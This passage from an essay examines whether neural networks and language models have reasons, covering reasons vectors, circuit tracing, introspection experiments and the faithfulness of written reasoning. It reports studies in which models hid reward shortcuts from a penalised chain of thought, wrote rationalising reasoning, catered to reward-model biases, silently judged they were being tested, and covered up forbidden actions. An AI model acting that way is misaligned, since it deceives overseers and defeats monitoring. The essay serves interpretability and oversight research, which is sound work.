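A neuron has some strength, perhaps zero, for every proposition that isn't already certain or impossible. The method can therefore describe neurons that respond to several different things and so don't fit a single label. For a group of neurons, we add their vectors, but their strengths don't always add up. For example, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) each support A with a strength of about 0.72, but their sum, which is the vector of h2, supports A with a strength of 1, not 1.43.

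Reasons vectors can also reveal a difference that a single counterfactual does not show. In the first of the two systems that ranked April, her mother's bribe cancelled the value of her Yale degree, while in the second the bribe only outweighed the degree. The first system, unlike the second, contains a neuron, max(0, Yale − bribe), that is active only for applicants who have the degree and did not bribe anyone, so its vector supports exactly that combination.

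### Digits and film reviews

Hornischer and Leitgeb first tried the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. As their worlds, they used a sample of 1,024 images, each with its correct label, that the network had not seen in training. In their example, a neuron supports "the image shows a 3" with strength 2.36, which raises the probability from one in ten to about 93%. Strengths were low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. Each output neuron strongly supported its own digit and counted against the others, as expected, since the network was trained to do this.

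The interventions are more informative. For images of a given digit, Hornischer and Leitgeb picked the 20 neurons in a 128-neuron hidden layer that counted most strongly against that digit. They replaced each activation *a* with *m* − 3*a*, where *m* is the neuron's average activation. This changed the network's answer every time, for every digit except 1. In a harder test, they used images of other digits, changed the activations of the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the target digit to *m* − 5*a*, and counted a success only if the network answered with the target. This worked about 60% of the time, except for 3, 4 and 9.

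The lower figure is better evidence because a disturbance is much less likely to turn other digits into 7s by accident than to stop the network from recognising a 7. A network that answered at random would output 7 only a tenth of the time, whereas any large enough disturbance can stop it from recognising a 7. To judge the first result, we would need to know how often equally large changes to 20 random neurons have the same effect.

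Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a network to have better reasons by adding a penalty whenever an output neuron gave its own digit too little support. Accuracy stayed at 99.1%, and the harder intervention now worked between 60% and 80% of the time for every digit. The network also became more robust to noise designed to fool it. At one high noise level, it classified 44.6% of images correctly, compared with 27.1% for an otherwise identical network. A second version of the penalty raised the intervention's success rate to well above 90% for every digit except 2 but did not improve robustness, so a network whose neurons line up more closely with our propositions is not always more reliable.

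They then studied a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using sentences from film reviews. A separate program ranked the sentences by sentiment, and the two propositions were that a sentence was among the 25 most positive or among the 25 most negative. They tested the model on 500 other sentences while altering only ten neurons in its last layer: the five that most strongly supported a sentiment and the five that counted most against it. This changed correct "positive" answers to "negative" in 97.9% of cases and did the reverse in 98.6%.

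These neurons are in the last layer, just before the model chooses its next word, so they may have had more to do with the answer it was about to give than with the film review. Another test partly addresses this concern. When Hornischer and Leitgeb altered the neurons while the model was writing freely about the film *Titanic*, what it wrote became noticeably more or less favourable.

### Whose reasons are they?

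Hornischer and Leitgeb call the set of worlds "the main conceptual choice" in their method. Changing this set can change the strength of support even when the network stays the same. Suppose that the first two of our four applicants, the ones with debts of 4, also rent their homes. Then h2 supports "the applicant rents her home" with strength 1, although the network receives no information about housing. If we instead choose four applicants with debts of 4, 1, 4 and 1, and the first two again rent, the vector is (2, 0, 2, 0). The probability of renting stays at 0.5, so the strength is 0.

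A large sample would remove coincidences like this one, but if people with large debts really are more likely to rent, h2 will still support "rents her home" however large the sample is. This is correct as a result about evidence, because someone who could see only that h2 was high would have a good reason to think that the applicant rents. But that reason would belong to the observer and not to the network, just as dark clouds give the person who sees them a reason to expect rain. On its own, the strength formula is a precise version of the information principle and has the same weakness.

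The strength is also the same whichever applicant the network is scoring, because it is calculated from the neuron's activations in all the worlds. So h2 supports "owes more than 3" with strength 1 even when the applicant has no debt. To explain one refusal, we have to add h2's activation for that applicant and how it affected her score.

The interventions give stronger evidence, because they show that later layers respond to the digit neurons much as the strengths predict. The network therefore uses the information that the observer reads from it. This test works well for digits because the network's outputs are digits too. The lending network has no output about debts or tenancies, so changing h2 shows that h2 lowers the score, but not which of the two labels is right. To choose between the labels, we have to look at h2's input, which is only the debt.

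Even then, it would be odd to say that the network *has* the reason. Hornischer and Leitgeb describe having a reason for a proposition as a propositional attitude, and their formulas describe how a rational agent's beliefs should change. The network adds up activations in a way that resembles this. But Graff denies that even a machine running his own additive logic of reasons would have reasons, and the digit experiments give no evidence against his view.

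### How circuit tracing works

To find out what a state in a large language model means, we have to trace both its causes and its effects. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this one prompt at a time.

Many neurons in language models seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. The researchers therefore build a *replacement model*. It keeps the original's attention layers, which move information from one word to another, but replaces the layers of neurons between them with a transcoder. This is a network that learns to produce the same outputs from features, only a few of which are active at once. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which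 about 235 were active for each word or word fragment.

In a test on a smaller research model, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next word in half of the cases. The test left out words that the original predicted easily. For a single prompt, the researchers can make the two models' outputs identical by holding the attention patterns fixed at the original's values and adding whatever the transcoder gets wrong as a separate, unexplained error. Because this procedure guarantees the match, the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

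The next step is to draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next words. The number on each arrow is the activation of the node it starts from multiplied by the weight that connects the two nodes. For the refused applicant, with h1 at 2 and h2 at 1, the numbers on the arrows into the score would be 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × (−2) = −2, which add up to her score of 0.

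Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A *pruning* algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers read examples of text in which each feature is active, label the features, and group those with similar roles into *supernodes*. In one prompt, the model had to complete the initials of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers treated the three as one. They group features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. Critics object that the resulting categories are human inventions.

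These steps yield only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or amplify the features in a supernode in that model and check whether the other supernodes and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. The model might do something similar, or its training data might have contained enough similar sentences for it to connect Dallas with Austin directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to find out how the model reaches its answer.

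According to the graph, the model reaches "Austin" in two ways. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and this group then jointly promote "Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, which look like a shortcut.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

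They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. In the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Swaps with other places also worked, although some that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

This result is impressive, but it comes from a selected group of successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their examples as a biased sample because they could only present mechanisms that their tools revealed. (Pafla and colleagues give the figure as about 35%, which doesn't match the original paper.) The Dallas case therefore shows that a language model can take an intermediate step without writing it down, but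 not how often models do so.

Some of the failures leave out what we would want to know when looking for reasons. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)" when that option is correct, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. The method holds attention patterns fixed and doesn't explain them, and in this case the model chose the answer mainly through attention. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question that are active unless something, such as a familiar name, suppresses them. To explain why the model answered confidently about someone it knew little about, we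 may have to explain why those features were off.

Other results concern goals, the largest gap in Chalmers's programme. The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Such changes had no effect on the last word when the researchers made them anywhere else.

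Here an internal state represents a word that the model has not yet written and influences the words leading up to it. That makes it a better candidate for a goal than a feature that is merely active during flattery. We can explain the earlier words by what they lead up to, much as Anscombe explained the movements of the man at the pump. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the researchers' tools may have missed the plan.

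### What a successful intervention shows

The California swap shows that the Texas features affected the answer. It is also evidence about their content, because merely damaging the model could have produced any word and would have been unlikely to produce Sacramento. The rest of the computation evidently uses whatever is in that position to determine which state's capital to output.

This helps with the problem of Davidson's climber, whose wish made his hands go slack without being his reason for letting go. Any sufficiently frightening thought would have had the same effect, whatever it was about. In the Dallas case, the researchers changed what the state was about, and the outcome changed to fit. Such a swap is therefore much better evidence than suppression that a state contributes to the output *because* of its content. It makes a deviant chain less plausible, though it doesn't completely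 rule one out.

An intervention does not establish that a state was the only or main cause of an output. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned in training to cater to the supposed biases of reward models, which are automatic systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the biases promoted this answer only weakly. Unrelated features, such as those for herbs, contributed more, apparently because the model had also acquired a habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the topic was cooking. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

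The model said "chocolate" partly to please the reward models and partly out of habit. Habit contributed more, but the answer would have been different without the other influence. The loan officer also had two reasons for his refusal, but Davidson assumed that only one of them had caused it. When both contribute, perhaps there is no single correct answer to "which was its reason?", even for someone who can see both.

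A state can also contribute to an output even when suppressing it changes nothing, because another pathway may be enough to produce the same output. When four identical copies of h2 replaced the original neuron, each contributed to the refusal, but switching off one of them left the refusal in place. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways in almost every prompt they investigated.

Labels can be wrong even when an intervention seems to confirm them. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, though it may describe the calculation differently when asked. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. This would make sense if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit and left the rest of the calculation unchanged. By the same logic, suppressing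 the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise skepticism about such interpretations of the numbers.

The researchers could also check their labels for arithmetic features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, although such a complete check is usually impossible. They found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. For example, a feature that responded to a 6 and a 9 had looked like one for any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every situation in which a model might refuse a request, so labels for features connected with refusal are probably less accurate.

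The procedure can make the agreement between a graph and an intervention look better than it is. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature across several layers, they hold the activations in those layers at set values, so some of the effects there are bound to match the graph. They also usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, which don't have these problems, and they chose labels and groups before measuring the effects.

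In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed a feature from the original model and compared the effect on other features with its influence on them in the graph. The rankings from the two measures had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The replacement model and the original responded similarly to a change one layer later, but their responses diverged badly over many layers. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features influence each other, but a poor guide to the exact size of effects many layers later.

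None of these tests shows whether the model takes Texas to support its answer. Researchers could come closer to Graff's demand by telling the model that it is looking at an old map on which Dallas belongs to another state, then checking whether the Texas features weaken. They could also give it a bad reason for moving Dallas and check whether the features stay active. If one internal state responded correctly in both cases, and the answer followed it each time, the model would be adjusting the step according to whether the reason it was given was good, which a scoring network cannot do with its weight on debt. That would be evidence about the ability Graff thinks machines lack, and not only about what causes what, though it would not settle whether the model had a reason in the full sense.

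### Mechanistic interpretability in 2026

Circuit tracing was part of an ambitious programme to break a whole model down into understandable parts and explain how they interact. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from that programme. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

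Lindsey mostly explains the change of priorities by new needs, and the change doesn't show that the original aim was impossible. Researchers have worried that they will learn less from what models write, because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also need to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The investigators want something very close to a motivating reason for each action, rather than for the model as a whole.

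Some newer tools suit this purpose because they read a state directly and don't require a complete graph. The Jacobian lens estimates which words a middle-layer activation tends to promote later on, and so which concepts the model is representing there. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports, as a preliminary result, that an improved version called the J++ lens more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as Texas in the earlier example.

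Some researchers doubt that circuit tracing needs a replacement model. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped persuade the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but he now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the evidence. Much of it came from an image network called InceptionV1, where almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. He blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. According to a summary by Africa (2026) in *David Africa's Shortform*, he judged that about 90% of neurons in a language model, Qwen3-32B, had one main job and that only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures.

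Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers could trace circuits through the model itself without worrying that a replacement works differently. Hornischer and Leitgeb's decision to read single neurons would also look more reasonable. But their question about who chooses the propositions would remain, since someone still has to decide what a neuron's main function is.

Even if every neuron were easy to interpret, the connections between them might not be. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that are useless or even harmful to a model's behaviour. These arise because many components share a limited set of numbers to communicate. Two features that are never active together can have a strong connection in the weights, so anyone who read the weights like a program would wrongly conclude that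 the connection plays a role. This research so far covers only a single-layer model. Small-scale work is also addressing the gap in how circuit tracing handles attention. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces the attention layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with features as well.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for putting activations into words. It trains two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe an activation in ordinary English, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Researchers don't have to choose a list of concepts, propositions or worlds beforehand, and the description can be a whole sentence, so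 in principle it could distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans".

But training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, whether or not they are true. It could therefore produce a phrase that reliably identifies an activation but misdescribes it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly encourages faithfulness, although they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested and had not said so. The researchers confirmed these cases with other methods.

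## When a model states its own reasons

Herbert's hiring agent left April off the shortlist and wrote that people with her record tend to move on quickly. This is stated reasoning, the text that a language model writes as its reasoning or as the explanation of its answer, and it can be read without tracing circuits inside the model. Herbert can understand it in at least three ways.

He might read it as a report on internal states. In that case it is true only if something in the network represented April as likely to leave, and that state helped keep her off the list. He might instead see the sentence as part of the computation. If the agent wrote it before choosing three names, the sentence became input for everything that followed and may have changed which names it chose. Or he might treat it as a commitment, a claim that the agent has to defend or withdraw when he objects.

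These readings need different evidence. Researchers can check a report against what they find inside the network. They can test whether a piece of text affected the answer by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes. They can only find out whether a speaker is committed to a claim by challenging it and watching what the speaker does next.

### How Claude says it adds

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares the parallel pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 with the model's own account. When the researchers asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without that guidance. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave a standard account of how people make such choices,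 which left out what had influenced their own.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that this kind of failure is unavoidable. When we ask a model to explain its answer, it produces the explanation the same way it produced the answer, by predicting one word after another. A true account of the mechanism would have to draw on the weights, activations or training data behind the answer. If the model can't access these while writing the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

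The argument depends on that "if". A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, stores some of the values it computed for each earlier word and uses them when it produces new words. So when a model explains an answer in the same conversation, it still has access to traces of the computation behind that answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether it uses them in the explanation.

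### Concepts placed in the activations

To check a model's report on an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is before they ask. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 that solved this problem by inserting a known state into the model. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the "bread" vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

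An answer counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before it mentioned the word, and then named the right concept. If it mentioned the word first, it might have worked out the concept by reading its own output. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injected vectors also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Most trials failed, some in odd ways. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

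Lindsey came closer to asking for reasons in another experiment. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if it were Claude Opus 4.1's own answer, and the model said it was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before that answer, the model said it had intended the word. Its answer about its intention therefore depended on an earlier internal state, which Sarkar's argument seems to rule out. But the model was wrong to say it had intended the word, because Lindsey had inserted it. The people in the choice blindness study similarly defended photographs they had not chosen.

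Several groups repeated the injection test on models whose weights are public. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on two very large models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, but neither named the right concept in more than 13.9% of trials at any layer. Neither model gave a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for one and 50 for the other, the test could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of a few per cent. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" three-quarters of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then make up an answer. Even the detections need some caution, because under injection at one of the settings where Qwen did well, it also claimed 29% of the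 time to feel as though it had hands.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested the stored values directly. They injected a concept only while a smaller Qwen model processed an earlier exchange, and removed it before asking about it. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also included an explanation of how a model might access its earlier states, the figures were 39.9% and 0.8%. With the prompt that worked best for naming concepts, the model almost always picked "programming" correctly from a list of nine but never picked "cats" or "bread". So at least in this model, some information about the injected concept reaches the answer. But the same explanation made a Llama model *less* accurate, and the Qwen model did about as well when the prompt included a false statement that researchers had retrained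 its weights.

A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that a state is absent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that in Gemma3-27B, certain features respond to an injection and suppress later "gate" features that otherwise produce the answer "no". The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. When they removed a direction in its activations associated with refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

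Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detection amounts to introspection. They added trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B, which had passed the original test, often classified these trials as injections. When it could choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, it performed near chance. It may simply have been responding to anything odd. They point out that a one-line program could reliably detect injections by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, without representing anything about itself.

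Lindsey had also required the report to come from a representation of the state, not just from an impulse to say "bread", but acknowledged that he hadn't shown this directly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that, before they answer, models do process information about their internal states and regulate whether a report expresses it. This dispute matters less to Herbert than how specific the reports are. A report caused by the right state would be useful to him even if the mechanism were as simple as a threshold, but "something is unusual" is much less specific than "I left April out because she would soon leave".

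He would also have a problem if a state affected the shortlist but never appeared in a report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes such a case. Researchers injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and they could still decode it at the point where the answer formed. The model could also learn to name the state without error. But apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did.

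### Reporting what counted in a choice

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied something much closer to a reason than an injected concept, which is artificial and does not have to be weighed against anything. They trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character gave random weights to five attributes, such as noise and price. The model saw which choices were correct but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers then asked it how much each attribute counted. Because the weights were random, the model could not use common sense to guess them.

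Early in training, the model already chose well. The weights its choices implied had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported. The second correlation rose to 0.83 later in training, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. In models that reported accurately, layer 38 mattered most for both choosing and reporting. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 did for choosing. Across 32 pairs of models, the parts used for the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The accurate reports therefore seem to draw on some of the same learned numbers as the choices, and "cannot" in Sarkar's title is too strong.

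But the result is narrow. Among the Qwen3 models trained in the standard way, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new preferences accurately, while two smaller ones tended to give reports that contradicted their choices. The model also described a general policy, not what had decided a particular case. A person can know that he is vain without knowing whether vanity made him boast last night. Singh and colleagues note that accurate reports in an earlier study of this kind could reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of the computation as it happens.

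A model's self-report may also add nothing to what an outsider could guess. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with no more computation. The evidence that models meet this standard is mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

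### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can help explain the answer even if it doesn't report on anything. When a person adds long numbers on paper, she writes a small 1 above the next column to use in the next step, not to describe her thinking. A model can use its own text in the same way, because each new word depends on the words before it.

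But the reasoning a model writes can also have no effect on its answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the models could still reach the correct answer. This is the same kind of test as setting h2 to 0 in the lending network, except that the researchers changed the text.

Miles Turpin and colleagues found a different problem in the same year. As *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises it, models can write reasoning that rationalises an answer they took from a superficial cue in the prompt. In one test, the correct option in every worked example was "(A)". The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and to justify it on other grounds in their written reasoning.

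Later models, trained specifically to reason before answering, mention such cues more often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a cue had influenced the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. But the rate depends heavily on the cue. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), another study gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single faithfulness score for a model would therefore be misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted cues. One sign is that a model gives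 the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time.

If a model leaves out a hint it used, its stated reasoning is incomplete, but the steps it wrote may still have helped it reach the answer the hint suggested. Researchers can sometimes check this by examining the model's internal computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When Claude needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. That alone is weak evidence that Claude made the calculation up, since their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. They found better evidence of made-up reasoning when they gave Claude a hint about the final answer, and it sometimes worked backwards, choosing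 intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

Training can also change what a model writes without a matching change in what it does. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

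Peters argued that stating a reason helps people act in line with it later. In Google's run, however, pressure on the model's stated reasons mainly changed the statements. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't solve the problem without it, because the text must then contribute to the answer. That condition now holds for fewer problems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among several changes that make oversight more difficult. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit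 for earlier models was about 6 minutes. If such a model writes out its steps for a 20-minute problem, we can no longer assume that it needed them.

### Reasons as commitments

The school method that Claude described is not how it added 36 and 59, but it is still an excellent reason to believe that the sum is 95, because anyone can check the steps, and whoever accepts them has to accept the answer. On the commitment reading, we judge a stated reason by whether it supports the answer, and the circuit that produced the answer is irrelevant.

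The philosopher Robert Brandom developed the best-known account of this kind in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He holds that a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment that other people can hold them to. The speaker may or may not be *entitled* to that commitment, and can lose the entitlement when the commitment conflicts with something else they have claimed. Brandom compares conversation to a game in which players keep score of what each is committed and entitled to.

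In these terms, the loan officer who cited his rule about debts is committed to refusing his equally indebted friend, even if this hasn't occurred to him. If a colleague finds that the officer has already approved the friend, he isn't entitled to his explanation until he reverses the approval or points to a relevant difference, and if he does neither, he has to withdraw it.

Brandom also explains what a claim means by its place in this game: what follows from it, what would support it and what it rules out. All of these depend on what else the speakers accept. "It's red" is a reason to think a berry is ripe if they take it to be a raspberry, but a reason to think it isn't if they take it to be a blackberry. Giving a reason means making a claim that can entitle someone to another claim. Brandom thinks nobody could do this alone, because others must keep score.

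Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies this standard to a single answer. In November 2025 he asked a Claude Sonnet model whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, and that AI companions can give "genuine comfort" but carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that regulation was appropriate and that a ban would be disproportionate.

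Muhammad then challenged the answer in two ways. He asked Claude to reconsider it using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps instead of banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies exploit lonely people by design, their users' choices are less free than the first answer assumed. Claude neither revised that assumption nor explained why exploitation should lead to regulation rather than a ban.

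Next he asked Claude to suppose that long-term studies show AI companions make users more withdrawn and harm their mental health. Claude agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had claimed, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. It did not say its claim about comfort had been false.

To pass, Claude would have had to withdraw that claim in its own voice, stop using comfort as an argument against a ban, and either find other support for its conclusion or give the conclusion up. It would also have had to stick to the change in later turns. Muhammad finds that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise a view but didn't fully revise its own. He concludes that such explanations are tools people use in giving reasons, and he doesn't think they clearly make the model a participant in that activity.

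This seems too harsh on the last answer. The studies were hypothetical, and nobody has to withdraw a claim because someone asks them to suppose it is false. "If that were so, I would have to reconsider" is often what a careful speaker should say. Muhammad replies that he objects only to caution that lets Claude describe how a claim could be defeated without ever accepting that one has been. A fairer test would give the model real evidence, let it respond, and then raise a different question to which the claim about comfort is relevant. If the model withdrew the claim but then used it again as though nothing had happened, the withdrawal would have been empty.

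Muhammad considers the objection that many people would also hedge if given his three prompts. He answers that people belong to a practice in which others can hold them to what they said and to any revision they make, whereas readers supply most of the continuity between Claude's answers. That may be true, but it changes the argument. If Claude lacks the standing to be bound by anything, then even a perfect withdrawal wouldn't have passed, so the three answers can't decide the matter. It depends instead on whether anything holds the model to its words afterwards. A later conversation that starts without the earlier text contains nothing to hold the model to, although a company could keep the record and answer for it.

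Sarkar reaches a similar practical conclusion without Brandom's theory. He thinks exoplanations can help people evaluate an answer, as long as nobody presents them as accounts of the mechanism. He suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first say that it can't, and then offer arguments for and against its answer. This would work well for the sum of 36 and 59, because the user can check every step.

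Relying on a model's stated reasons works less well when the user has to take the model's word for something. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in legal databases. The court sanctioned the lawyers. In Brandom's terms, the lawyers had made the claims to the court, and ChatGPT's assurance did not entitle them to do so.

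## The objection that the categories come from the researchers

A language model writes its own stated reasons, but its activations are only numbers, so anyone who looks for reasons among them has to supply the words. Researchers must decide which activations belong together and what to call them before they can report that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Pafla and colleagues object that people then mistake these labels for the model's own concepts. If they are right, we may learn more from "the Texas features" about how people sort the world than about how the model works.

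### Inscription errors

Programmers of older AI systems listed the objects, properties and relations a system would deal with, and the system failed when it met something that wasn't on the list. Neural networks did better partly because they learn directly from images and text, without such a list. Pafla and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse this change, because it turns the network's states back into a short list of named items. They call these names and groupings an "ontological scaffold", where an ontology is a view of what things there are. Their main evidence is the supernodes that Anthropic's researchers put together by hand.

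Pafla and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith argues that people divide the world into objects in different ways for different purposes, rather than finding it already divided. He counts this among the main achievements of intelligence. He compares concepts to islands, which look separate only because water hides the land that connects them. He thinks early AI failed because its designers took their own way of dividing the world for granted.

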